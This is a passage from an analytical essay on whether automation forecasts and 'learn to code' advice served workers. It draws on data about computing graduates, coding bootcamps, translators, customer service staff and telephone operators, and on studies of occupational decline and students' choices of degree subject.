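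The earnings figure is hard to believe. If only the 6 percent who took the course benefited, their earnings would have had to more than double to raise the whole school's average by 8 percent. Extra computing degrees can't explain it, because a 5-percentage-point effect on 6 percent of students produces about one additional degree for every 300 students. Either schools made other improvements when they added the courses, or the estimate is much too high by chance. When Liu and colleagues estimated the effect on the earnings of students who took a course, the result was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

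The earnings data also leave out federal employees, the self-employed and people who work outside Maryland, which is a serious gap in a state next to Washington, DC. The data end in 2022, just before the job market for young programmers weakened. Google helped fund the later summary of the study, but the earnings result is the same in both versions.

The effect on degrees is more believable, and Liu and colleagues found it was at least as large for Black students and students from poorer families as for others. Taking a course made no difference to whether students finished high school or went to college on time. About 85 percent of those who took any of these courses took only one, so the time commitment was small. A class lets teenagers find out whether they enjoy programming before they choose a degree, which is a good reason to take one even if the 8 percent figure turns out to be wrong.

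### Computing degrees

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* gives figures for graduates aged 22 to 27. Techstrong.it reproduces some of them by subject, using figures that appeared in February 2026 and come from a 2024 survey. The underemployed are graduates in jobs that do not usually require a degree. The last column of the table combines the first two to estimate the share of graduates in the labour force who have a job that requires a degree. For computer science, that share is 0.93 × 0.809, or 75 percent.

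| Degree subject | Unemployed | Underemployed | Median pay | In a graduate job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7.0% | 19.1% | $87,000 | 75% |
| Computer engineering | 7.8% | 15.8% | $90,000 | 78% |
| Philosophy | 5.1% | 47.1% | $52,000 | 50% |
| All subjects | 4.2% | 39.4% | $58,000 | 58% |

Headlines have concentrated on the unemployment rates in the first column. *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026) reports that computer science had the fifth-highest rate of any subject. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) points out that graduates in philosophy, art history and ethnic studies are more likely to be employed than those in computer science. But philosophy graduates are much less likely to be in a job that needs a degree. Even if we count the unemployed as earning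 nothing, expected pay is about $81,000 for computer science graduates, compared with $49,000 for philosophy graduates and $56,000 for graduates in all subjects.

These figures come from small samples. In the previous year's data, unemployment was 6.1 percent in computer science and 7.5 percent in computer engineering, but the Economic Innovation Group calculated that the true rate for computer engineering could have been anywhere from 4 to 11 percent. The rise in computer science from 6.1 to 7.0 percent could be partly or wholly due to chance. In their own analysis, Hollingsworth and Forster found unemployment of about 7.1 percent in the two subjects combined, but they may have used the same survey, so the similar result adds little confirmation.

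There are no newer figures by subject. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that unemployment among graduates of all subjects fell to 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, while underemployment rose slightly to 42.5 percent. Computing graduates are a small part of that group, so their rates could be moving in a different direction.

The value of learning to code depended heavily on when a person graduated, and for the 2016 cohort the advice was excellent. Computer science graduates that year started on roughly $19,000 a year more than mechanical engineering graduates from the same university, according to *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark* (Wilkie-Rogers, 2026), which uses data from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. That gap was very large compared with the median salary for recent graduates of all subjects, which the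 New York Fed put at $43,000 in 2015. The 2016 computer science graduates also had six years of experience by the time hiring collapsed.

The 2021 cohort graduated into a boom. Software job postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022. That year, five large technology companies hired about half of the new Carnegie Mellon University computer science graduates who went straight into work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (2026). Layoffs followed within a year or two. How the 2021 cohort has done since is harder to establish, because figures for 22- to 27-year-olds combine about six years of graduates. Among young computer and information science graduates overall, unemployment rose from just under 4 percent in 2022 to just under 6 percent in 2023, but 90 percent had a job in 2023, a higher share than in any year of the decade before the pandemic.

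People who graduated in 2025 had a harder start. The five biggest employers took less than 32 percent of Carnegie Mellon's computer science graduates that year. But 367 employers hired the school's students, up from 267 in 2022, and the typical starting salary was $140,000, about the same as in 2022 after inflation. Carnegie Mellon is one of the best places in the world to study computing, and only half of the graduates who answered its survey disclosed their pay, so these results overstate how well computer science graduates did in general. Nationally, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies education and work, found that prospects for computer science graduates had clearly deteriorated by 2025 but were still better than for graduates in most other subjects, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

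Employers planned to pay computer science graduates an average of $81,535 in 2026, nearly 7 percent more than the year before. *Despite the constant 'job apocalypse' warnings* (Fore, 2026) reports this figure from a survey of 150 organisations. The average covers only planned pay for hires, so it leaves out graduates who found no job in computing.

Data on all graduates look worse. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rated each degree subject's exposure to AI by the occupations its graduates entered before large language models arrived, then tracked how graduates fared after late 2022. Among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Starting salaries in software can therefore rise while the typical graduate earns less.

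Analysts disagree about whether computing graduates are being pushed into other work. LinkedIn found that a smaller share of new computer science graduates become software engineers than a few years ago. Economic Innovation Group's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI* found little change in the share who enter the usual occupations for their degree. Both findings can be true if graduates who no longer become software engineers find other computing jobs.

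The financial gain from choosing computer science over another technical degree has shrunk. By 2024, computer scientists earned less than $10,000 more than mechanical engineers. Suppose computer scientists earned $87,000 and mechanical engineers $78,000, and 4 percent of young mechanical engineers were unemployed. Unemployment among computer scientists would then have to reach about 14 percent to cancel their pay advantage. Computer science still paid more in 2024, but a small preference for engineering could outweigh the difference.

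### How long the advantage lasts

Starting pay makes computing degrees look better than they are over a whole career. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) explains why with a model in which workers get better at a task the longer they do it, while employers keep replacing old tasks with new ones that everyone must learn from scratch. Where tasks change quickly, experience is worth less, so pay rises more slowly with age.

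Skill requirements change faster in computing than in other fields. Deming and Noray compared job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They found that in 2019, 47 percent of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been rare or unknown in 2007, compared with 29 percent for all jobs and under 20 percent in education and law. About 16 percent of the computing advertisements from 2007 asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

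According to a study summarised in RealClearPolicy's *Running Hard, But Not Keeping Up* (2020), graduates in applied technical subjects such as computer science and engineering earn 44 percent more than graduates in non-technical subjects at age 24, but only 14 percent more at 35. Deming and Noray's *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, an earlier version of the study, also found that the return to these degrees falls by more than half in the first decade.

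Suppose other graduates earn $50,000 at 24 and $80,000 at 35, and that both their pay and the technical graduate's percentage lead change steadily in between. The technical graduate's lead falls from $22,000 a year to about $11,000. It adds up to about $216,000 over the twelve years, with nearly three-fifths of that coming in the first six. A slump at the start of a career is especially expensive for computing graduates because that is when their degree adds most to their pay.

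Most of the earnings data are from 2009 to 2017 and compare people of different ages rather than following the same people over time. Some of the 35-year-olds had started work around the dot-com crash of 2000, which may have held back their pay. But Deming and Noray found the same basic pattern in other surveys and after adjusting for academic ability, so the crash probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

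Their model also implies that rapid change favours young people, who have just learned the newest skills. Since 2022, however, employers have preferred experienced staff. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, told Hollingsworth and Forster that the industry now wants people who can supervise AI tools without blindly accepting their output, which experienced workers do better. If that preference lasts, a computing degree may lose some of its early advantage without gaining a later one.

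### Why entry-level jobs became scarce

The downturn started before AI could write much software by itself, though AI gets much of the blame. The advertisements on Indeed peaked several months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Wilkie-Rogers attributes the early fall in hiring to the rise in interest rates that year, which made investors less willing to fund growth, and to layoffs that left experienced engineers competing with beginners. CBS News cites New York Fed researchers who also think technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

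Meanwhile, the number of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, according to Hollingsworth and Forster. If 7.1 percent of them were looking for work, about 336,000 were not, and most of those had jobs. Ten years earlier there were about 120,000 recent graduates. Employers have therefore absorbed far more young computing graduates than they used to, and unemployment rose because universities produced them even faster. Each student who followed the advice made it slightly worse for the others, as happens with any career advice that becomes popular enough.

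Part of the problem affects young graduates in every subject. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes the rise to weak hiring across all industries, including those with little exposure to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment rate in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. These studies are good evidence against a general AI shock to graduates, but computing is too small a part of the total for the studies to rule out a shock in that field.

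Offshoring is unlikely to explain the sudden change, because companies could already send programming abroad in 2021, when they were hiring eagerly at home. Immigration rules matter more for foreign students in the United States, who usually need an employer to sponsor a visa. Samir Khuller, who chairs computer science at Northwestern University, says many of the smaller companies now hiring have no experience sponsoring visas.

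AI was probably a minor cause of the fall in 2022 and 2023 and has become a larger one since. Orr and colleagues found that graduates did worse in subjects more exposed to AI, and employment of workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations is well below what we would expect from trends elsewhere. But exposure was also highest where interest rates and over-hiring did the most damage, so neither finding cleanly separates the effect of AI from theirs. If hiring recovers as borrowing gets cheaper, that would suggest interest rates mattered more, but AI is the more likely cause if young programmers remain out of work while experienced ones are in demand.

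### Retraining adults as programmers

Coal miners became the symbol of the advice to learn to code. In 2015 Bit Source, a start-up in Pikeville, Kentucky, offered to train former coal workers as programmers, and more than 900 people applied for about ten places. In 2019 Joe Biden told a campaign audience that anybody who could throw coal into a furnace could "learn how to program, for God's sake". Some of them could, but Bit Source chose roughly the best one in ninety applicants, so its results are weak evidence about the rest. Former students of Mined Minds, which offered free coding classes in West Virginia and Pennsylvania, said it had promised them jobs that never came, and some sued.

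Most adults who retrained went to coding bootcamps, private schools that teach programming in a few months. BloomTech, formerly Lambda School, charged $20,000 for courses of six to nine months. Nearly all its students paid nothing up front and agreed to pay a share of their income later if they found a suitable job paying at least $50,000.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, found that BloomTech had deceived its students (*BloomTech Inc., d/b/a Bloom Institute of Technology*, 2024). The school told them that its financing agreements were not loans, although the agreements carried an average finance charge of about $4,000. It also advertised that as many as 86 percent of graduates found jobs, while its internal figures were closer to 50 percent and sometimes as low as 30 (CFPB press release, 2024). The regulator permanently banned BloomTech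 from consumer lending, fined the company and its founder about $164,000 in total, and cancelled the agreements of graduates who had not had a qualifying job in the past year.

The false placement rates could have reversed a student's decision. Someone earning $3,000 a month who left work for six months to attend would give up $18,000 in pay. A programming job at $50,000 a year would pay $14,000 a year more than the old job, or $70,000 more over five years, and about $24,000 of that would go to the school. A student who found no such job would pay the school nothing but would still have lost the $18,000.

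| Chance of a programming job | Expected gain over five years |
|---|---|
| 86% | +$21,600 |
| 50% | +$5,000 |
| 30% | −$4,200 |

Even the lower rates may overstate the school's effect, because some students would have found better jobs without it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing applicants who won a place with similar applicants who did not. In such trials, some American programmes that train people for a particular industry have raised earnings, including Per Scholas, which prepares people for jobs in IT support. These programmes screen applicants carefully, work closely with employers, and mostly serve low-paid workers, whom they prepare for jobs that are easier to enter than programming. Their success is therefore weak evidence for retraining a 50-year-old miner as a software developer.

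"Learn to code" was therefore worst for the people least able to recover from a mistake. An 18-year-old who disliked programming could easily change subjects, but a laid-off worker with a family had perhaps one chance to retrain and had to rely on placement rates that the school had a strong incentive to inflate.

### What the advice got wrong about machines

By late 2026 AI was writing much of the code at the companies that computing students most wanted to join. Hollingsworth and Forster report that Microsoft, Meta and Google are giving AI a larger share of the work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct Claude and review the results. Other employers are probably behind, because Anthropic builds these tools and adopts them early.

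Writing code is only part of a developer's job. If it takes up 40 percent of a developer's time and a machine writes 90 percent of the code, each piece of software needs 36 percent less labour, ignoring the time spent checking the machine's work. By Bessen's formula, employment would then fall by 20 percent if the elasticity of demand for software is 0.5, and rise by 25 percent if it is 1.5. Cheaper software has created a great deal of new demand in the past, but nobody knows how much more software people will want at a much lower price.

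Nicholas Mattei, who teaches computer science at Tulane University, says companies now ask for graduates who can step straight into something like middle management, which he calls "kind of crazy". Camp warns that if employers don't train beginners, they will have no mid-career staff in a few years. Some employers may eventually hire more beginners in response, but each has a reason to let its competitors pay for the training.

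Writing code was among the first kinds of skilled office work that AI could do well, though supporters of "learn to code" assumed it would be among the last. Many jobs they considered less secure still depend on people. Computing degrees nevertheless paid well for most of a decade, because companies wanted far more software than their staff could write and machines couldn't yet help much. Advisers who recommended computing in 2012 for its pay and job openings had good reasons, but those who recommended it as protection against automation were wrong, even though their students may have done very well. Hinton made roughly the opposite mistake when he said to stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them.

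Code.org's president, Karim Meghji, still argues that AI makes computer science "more essential", but he now adds that "we don't need everyone to become a software engineer".

The timing also favoured adults over the children the campaigns targeted. Someone who was 18 when the slogan took off in 2012 could graduate in 2016 and work for six years in a very strong job market. A child who was nine when Code.org released its video in early 2013 turned 22 around 2025 and started looking for work as AI was taking over coding.

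## Which warnings came true, and would heeding them have helped?

Radiologists and truck drivers became famous cases because the predicted job losses did not come. People retell confident forecasts that failed for years because they make good stories, but most people never notice when an occupation shrinks as predicted. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings and 20 come true. If the public remembers half of the false alarms but only a tenth of the correct warnings, it will remember 40 false alarms and 2 correct warnings, and conclude that about 5 percent of warnings come true rather than 20 percent.

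Occupation size adds to this bias because headlines favour occupations with millions of workers, which seldom collapse. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data for 1999 to 2018, 15 percent of jobs in small occupations (under 50,000 people) were in occupations that shrank by 30 percent or more per decade, compared with 6 percent of jobs in large occupations (over 250,000 people).

Studying only occupations that shrank creates the opposite bias. It can show what happens to people when a warning is right, but not how often warnings are right.

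### Telemarketers, switchboard operators and ticket agents

The 2008–18 figures below come from the Bureau and the 2019–24 figures from Broady and colleagues, whose data leave out the self-employed.

| Occupation | Projected jobs 2008–18 | Actual jobs 2008–18 | Actual jobs 2019–24 | Average pay 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% | −51% | +22% |
| Switchboard operators | – | – | −47% | +28% |
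| Ticket agents | +8% | −21% | +3% | +8% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% | −9% | +14% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% | −7% | +22% |

Consumer prices rose by about 23 percent between 2019 and 2024, so of these five groups only switchboard operators clearly gained in real terms.

Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99 percent probability of automation. They were right that the occupation would shrink, but in the first decade the main causes were do-not-call registries and caller ID, neither of which automates a telemarketer's work. For 2019–29 the Bureau projected a 14 percent decline and expected digital marketing to contribute more to it than AI. The occupation lost half its jobs in the first five years of that period, and nobody has established how much of the loss was due to AI.

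Roughly four in five of the telemarketing jobs that existed in 2008 had disappeared by 2024. Most people who ignored the warning probably lost little, because the job takes little training and few people plan to stay. The warning was more useful to people who wanted steady telephone work, because they could have answered customers' calls instead of making sales calls, an occupation that grew by a third over the next decade.

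Switchboard operators are a clearer case of automation, since telephone systems now route calls that operators used to connect. But the pandemic also emptied many offices between 2019 and 2024, and Broady and colleagues do not try to separate the causes. They suggest that pay may have risen in shrinking occupations partly because the workers who remained were more experienced. Operators who lost their jobs did not benefit from the 28 percent rise. Someone who heeded the warning in 2019 probably gained, if another office job at similar pay was available.

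Ticket agents lost their work mainly to websites, which automated part of the job and left part to customers, without needing AI. The Bureau did not warn of this in its official projections, where it expected growth after a decade of heavy losses. By the time Frey and Osborne gave ticket agents a score of 0.61 in 2013, much of the job loss had already happened. Someone who ignored that score and joined in 2019 found that the number of jobs held up over the next five years, but average pay fell by about an eighth after inflation. Even a correct forecast of the number of jobs would not have helped them foresee the fall in pay.

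### Were the warnings about translators wrong or early?

The translation industry has speculated about AI replacing people since Google Translate launched in 2006, according to Michigan Public (2024). For more than a decade, the worry seemed unfounded. The number of interpreters and translators in the United States grew from 50,900 in 2008 to 76,100 in 2018, more than twice the growth the Bureau had projected. As late as June 2024, Michigan Public wrote that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived".

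By then the official forecasts were becoming too optimistic. Slator, which covers the language industry, reported that the Bureau expected the number to rise from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026. A later Slator article put it at about 78,300 in 2023, and O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* lists 75,300 for 2024. The occupation therefore lost about 3,000 jobs in a year and would have to add 5,000 in the next two to meet the forecast.

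Machines had also been taking work from translators during the 2010s, though the number of translators still grew because demand for translation was rising. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. The result held when they used a statistical method designed to separate the software's effect from other differences between places. In an account of the study for Convoco, Frey, Osborne's co-author, estimates that machine translation kept about 28,000 translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. Without it, the occupation would have been more than a third larger.

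Convoco reports that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021. Its revenue rose 10 percent while consumer prices rose about 18 percent, so it shrank in real terms.

Freelance translators lost work early. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* found that when Google introduced translation based on neural networks, the number of translation jobs on one of the largest freelance platforms fell considerably for the languages it covered. Standardised work declined more than creative work. A second decline came with large language models. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that new translation projects on major online platforms fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

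Pay fell as well. Many agencies now have a machine produce the first draft and pay a freelancer to correct it. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the newspaper that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it did this. A translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. Another translator, who works between Spanish, English and Estonian, said that agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half. Correcting a machine's draft carefully can also be harder than translating, because the translator must check two texts against each other. Some companies are now dropping the human check.

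These individual accounts can't show how many translators Europe has lost, but they fit the American data. Translators' share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, and their typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time, according to the Financial Times. Those figures leave out freelancers, who have probably done worse. They also seem to combine translators with interpreters, as the official statistics do. Interpreters work with speech, often in courts and hospitals, where mistakes can be serious. If machines have replaced less of their work, the combined figures understate translators' losses.

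The Financial Times reports that growth in the number of translators slowed in about 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's count of 25,200 more jobs in 2018 than in 2008. The Bureau includes the self-employed, so some of the growth may have been in freelance work, which had the least protection when demand fell.

The warnings were wrong about jobs in the 2010s, and early if they were about the 2020s. Whether a person gained by heeding them depends on when they started. Someone who began a degree in 2008 and became a translator in 2012 had about a decade before the number of jobs began to fall. But giving up that career would not necessarily have cost them much money. The median interpreter or translator earned $46,120 in 2016, according to Slator, which was 25 percent more than the median for all workers but not much more than the $43,000 recent graduates of all subjects earned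 in 2015. Someone with no strong preference could have chosen another graduate job and lost little, but someone who loved languages would have given up work they enjoyed to avoid a danger more than ten years away.

The warning was much more useful for the 2019 cohort. Those translators had paid for a degree and become fluent in a second language, and average pay then fell by about 7 percent in five years, after adjusting for inflation. Translators who planned to fall back on another job that used languages faced the same threat. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for every foreign language in their study, including Spanish, Chinese and German.

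BLS projects that employment of interpreters and translators will grow 2 percent between 2025 and 2035, with about 6,000 openings a year, or roughly one for every 13 existing jobs. The median salary was $60,170 in May 2025. These figures may make the occupation look healthier than it is to people choosing a career now. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse to correct machine drafts, and that less skilled people are stepping in as they leave. Each such departure counts as an opening, even though a graduate may not want the job.

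### Customer service representatives

Customer service jobs, like translation jobs, grew before they declined. The number of representatives in the United States rose nearly twice as fast as projected between 2008 and 2018, even as automated phone menus spread and companies moved call centres abroad, so the warnings looked like another false alarm. The occupation has shrunk since 2019.

The decline seems to be speeding up. Employment fell by 7 percent in the five years to 2024, or about 1.5 percent a year, and then by 4.8 percent in the year to May 2025. This is consistent with AI taking over more of the work, but offshoring and self-service websites could also contribute, and no study has separated their effects. Layoffs continued in 2026. In February the clothing company H&M announced 181 job cuts at a Chicago call centre, though it did not mention AI. The Bureau expects a further decline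 of only about 5 percent by 2035, roughly what the occupation lost in the year to May 2025.

People who heeded a warning in 2008 lost little, because other clerical work paid about the same. Those who ignored one in 2019 were unlucky but also lost little, because representatives learn most of the job after they are hired. They can take the job while there is work and start looking elsewhere when employers begin to cut back. Translators can't do this as easily, because they must pay for their training years before they know how much work there will be.

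### What workers lose when their occupation declines

The best evidence on how much occupational decline harms workers comes from Sweden. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022), Edin, Evans and colleagues followed people from 1985, when they were aged 25 to 36, until 2013. They identified occupations, such as typist and telephone operator, that had lost more than a quarter of their jobs in the United States since the mid-1980s, and matched them to Swedish ones. They compared Swedes who had started in those occupations with people of the same age, sex, education, pay and county who had started in others.

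On average, people in the declining occupations earned 2 to 5 percent less over the 28 years, or six to seventeen months' pay. The lowest-paid third within each occupation lost 8 to 11 percent, or two to three years' pay, and were employed for over a year less. Losses were similar when new technology had caused the decline. Many people moved to other occupations, and few of them needed long retraining.

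Occupational decline can harm workers' health as well as their finances. Hernnäs, in *Mortality Morbidity and Occupational Decline*, found that Swedish workers in declining occupations spent more days in hospital and used more prescription drugs for mental health problems and for alcohol and drug abuse. They also faced a higher risk of death, especially if they were among the lowest-paid in their occupation.

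The earnings figures give a rough estimate of what a warning is worth. As shown earlier, if Frey and Osborne's high-risk list had included every occupation that declined steeply, about 19 percent of workers in the listed occupations would have been in one that did. If being in such an occupation costs 5 percent of earnings, the expected loss from ignoring the list is 0.19 × 5, or about 1 percent. Avoiding a high-risk occupation therefore makes financial sense only if the alternative pays almost as well. If the alternative pays 3 percent less, following the warning costs more than it saves.

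The Swedish declines were gradual, however. Over the 28 years, employment in the declining occupations fell about 20 to 33 percent behind the others, or around 1 percent a year, whereas American telemarketing lost 13 percent of its jobs every year between 2019 and 2024. If a faster decline tripled the loss to 15 percent of earnings, ignoring the list would still cost only about 3 percent on average. But AI could also make steep declines much more common, which would raise both the chance of a loss and its size. Edin and colleagues warn that professionals could lose more than the estimates suggest, because they have invested heavily in skills of little use elsewhere. Sweden also spends a lot on helping people change jobs, although the same researchers found similarly modest average losses in less precise American data.

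### Advice not to enter and advice to leave

The same forecast can be a good reason not to enter an occupation but a poor reason to leave it, as the history of telephone operators shows. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed equipment that let customers dial their own calls, usually converting a smaller city all at once. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that AT&T converted at different times with those it had not yet converted by 1940.

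After a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Yet young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those who came before them. More of them became secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants, usually for less. Most would have lost little by following advice not to become an operator. That advice would have been less useful where other work was scarce, since young women did worse in manufacturing cities and places hit hard by the Depression.

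Women who were already operators had a harder time. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later than operators in cities that had not changed over. Operators who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. A government survey published in 1933 recorded what 78 displaced operators were doing a year later. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops and eight in clerical jobs. Many of them had been unemployed in between and now earned less. Seven were doing much the same work as before, as switchboard operators in other businesses.

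These losses don't prove that the women should have left sooner. An experienced worker who leaves takes an immediate pay cut that they might never have faced if they had stayed. Somebody who earns $50,000 and could get $45,000 in another occupation would lose $22,500 in pay if they stayed until they lost their job and then needed six months to find the $45,000 job. But they would earn an extra $5,000 for each year they stayed, so staying is better if the job lasts more than four and a half years. A beginner who could start in either occupation on the same pay gives up nothing by choosing the other one, and should take the warning much more seriously.

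Waiting is less attractive if it makes the next job harder to find. A worker who is 40 now may be 50 when the layoffs come, and will compete with former colleagues who are looking at the same time. If the search took a year instead of six months, the old job would have to last nine years to make staying worthwhile.

In Sweden, Edin and colleagues found no evidence that people who stayed in declining occupations did significantly worse than those who left. This is weaker support for staying than it seems, because some of the leavers had been pushed out and others may have left for good offers. But it does not support a general rule that workers should leave early.

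For people already in an occupation, how fast it shrinks matters more than whether it shrinks. The number of ticket agents fell by a little over 2 percent a year between 2008 and 2018, slowly enough for employers to make most of the cuts by not replacing people who left. Even if telemarketers had left at the bank tellers' rate of 9 percent a year, employers would have had to lay off about 4 percent of them a year between 2019 and 2024.

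## Do people change their plans because of automation forecasts?

A warning about automation can help people in declining occupations, or harm people in thriving ones, only if they act on it. People change their plans when machines or layoffs affect jobs around them. The evidence that they act on forecasts alone is much weaker, and most of it concerns what people say they will do.

### Telling workers how automatable their jobs are

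The most detailed experiment comes from Germany. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, surveyed 3,012 employed people online in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Each person named their occupation and guessed what percentage of its core tasks machines could do. A randomly chosen group then saw the figure from the Job-Futuromat, a public website of the German employment agency's research institute, while the others saw no figure. The website's figure measures exposure, since it is based on experts' judgements about which tasks existing technology could fully automate.

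About two-thirds of the workers guessed too low, and only 11 percent came within five percentage points of the official figure. In occupations where machines could do at least half of the core tasks, the median guess was 30 percent, while the median official figure was 75 percent. Workers in these occupations guessed much the same as everyone else, so evidently few of them had seen the public figures.

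Workers who saw the figure became slightly more worried about their future, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also said they were more willing to train.

| Stated intention | Average without the figure | Effect on all workers | Effect in highly automatable occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking a long training course within two years | 40.7% | +2.3 points | +4.6 points |
| Chance of retraining for another occupation within two years | 27.1% | +3.4 points | +5.2 points |
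| Share of wages they would give up while training | 9.6% | +1.3 points | +2.6 points |

Nobody checked whether these people went on to train, and their answers are hard to take literally. If the answers were accurate, more than a quarter of German workers would have started retraining for a new occupation by mid-2024. The sums of money are also small. A long course meant at least 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work, and an extra 2.6 percent of three weeks' wages is about €60 for someone earning €3,500 a month.

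The survey did record one action, which was accepting an offer of more information about courses and funding. Everybody received the offer at the end, and 39 percent accepted. Those who had seen the figure for their occupation were no more likely to accept than those who hadn't.

Lergetporer and colleagues asked people which occupation they would retrain for. Those who had seen the automation figure for their own occupation chose jobs that were, if anything, slightly more automatable than the jobs chosen by those who hadn't. They had learned nothing about the alternatives.

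Lergetporer and colleagues describe the low guesses as misperceptions and cite research in which the official measure helps predict employment growth. After seeing the official figure, workers in highly automatable occupations raised their estimates for their own jobs by about 13 points, but their new estimates were still far below it. Some scepticism was reasonable, because the figure assumes that workers spend equal time on every core task, and high exposure often doesn't lead to job losses.

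Reassurance seems to have even less effect on plans than warnings do. In an earlier experiment that Lergetporer and colleagues summarise, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg told people that automation had not reduced total employment. People worried less, but their stated plans did not change.

### When robots arrive in town

Most studies of what people did concern machines already in use. Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023), in *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, compared local labour markets in the United States that adopted industrial robots at different rates. For every additional robot, about four more people enrolled in college, mostly at local community colleges, and graduates shifted towards more applied subjects. American employers installed about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, so the estimate implies nearly half a million extra enrolments.

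The main reason was that students gave up less pay by going to college. Suppose a two-year course costs $8,000 in fees and a student could otherwise earn $30,000 a year in a factory. The course then costs $68,000 in total, including lost pay. If robots take over the factory job and the best remaining job pays $20,000 a year, the total falls to $48,000, even though the fees and the value of the degree are the same. People can respond to that drop without reading a forecast.

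The number of people who enrolled is better established than their reasons for enrolling. In an account of an earlier version of the study, Di Giacomo and Lerch put the number at five per robot and gave more weight to the growing pay gap between graduates and other workers as a reason.

### The flight from computing

Computing enrolment in the United States is falling fast. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that in the year to autumn 2026 it fell 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent at graduate level. Total enrolment hardly changed, and health subjects grew by 6.2 percent at four-year colleges. Computing enrolment had already fallen 8 percent in 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, which makes the total fall over the two years nearly a fifth.

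Not all of these students have given up on technical work. The National Student Clearinghouse reports rapid growth in data science and data analytics, which had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025. Some may have chosen a similar degree with a different name. At graduate level, The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also points to new limits on federal loans.

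Many students say AI has changed their plans. Digital Watch's *Gallup finds AI is shaping some college students' academic choices* reports that of 3,801 associate and bachelor's degree students Gallup surveyed in October 2025, 16 percent said they had changed their field because of AI's potential impact. The figure was roughly 10 percent in a survey of more than 9,500 first-year students that WTOP (2026) describes. Gallup did not ask which way its respondents had moved. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) gives the share as 25 percent among technology students. If that means students who study technology now, some of them may have moved into it because of AI.

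Analysts disagree about whether students are avoiding all subjects vulnerable to AI or only computing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*, reports that Goldman Sachs scored more than 180 degree subjects by the risk that AI will displace workers in the jobs their graduates take. Goldman found that students moved away from the riskier subjects in 2025–26, but found no such pattern before 2024–25. The Economic Innovation Group instead scored subjects by their exposure to AI and found that enrolment in the most exposed fifth was 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2017.

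Much of the disagreement is about engineering, which is growing. The Economic Innovation Group counts it as highly exposed, while Lichtenberg counts it among the less exposed fields. The Economic Innovation Group also found that more exposed subjects tended to grow less between 2024 and 2025. It calls this trend statistically insignificant, but the estimate is 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual significance threshold of about 2. The evidence is consistent with a modest general move away from exposed subjects and a much larger one away from computing.

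The timing suggests that students responded at least partly to the job market. Computing enrolment grew rapidly for a decade after Frey and Osborne suggested that computers might take over much of the work, and it fell sharply only in 2025 and 2026, after the job market for young programmers had weakened. Lichtenberg quotes a Goldman economist who says such adjustments have usually taken a few years, because students first have to see how graduating friends get on. But people also talked much more about AI replacing programmers over the same period, so the two influences can't be separated using enrolment figures. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, a 2025 study of several institutions, 79 percent of high-school students said generative AI had no influence on whether they chose to study computing.

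Radiology is a better test of whether forecasts alone change people's plans, because Hinton's warning came while radiologists were doing well. Applications fell by about a tenth, then recovered.

### When the forecast and the market disagree

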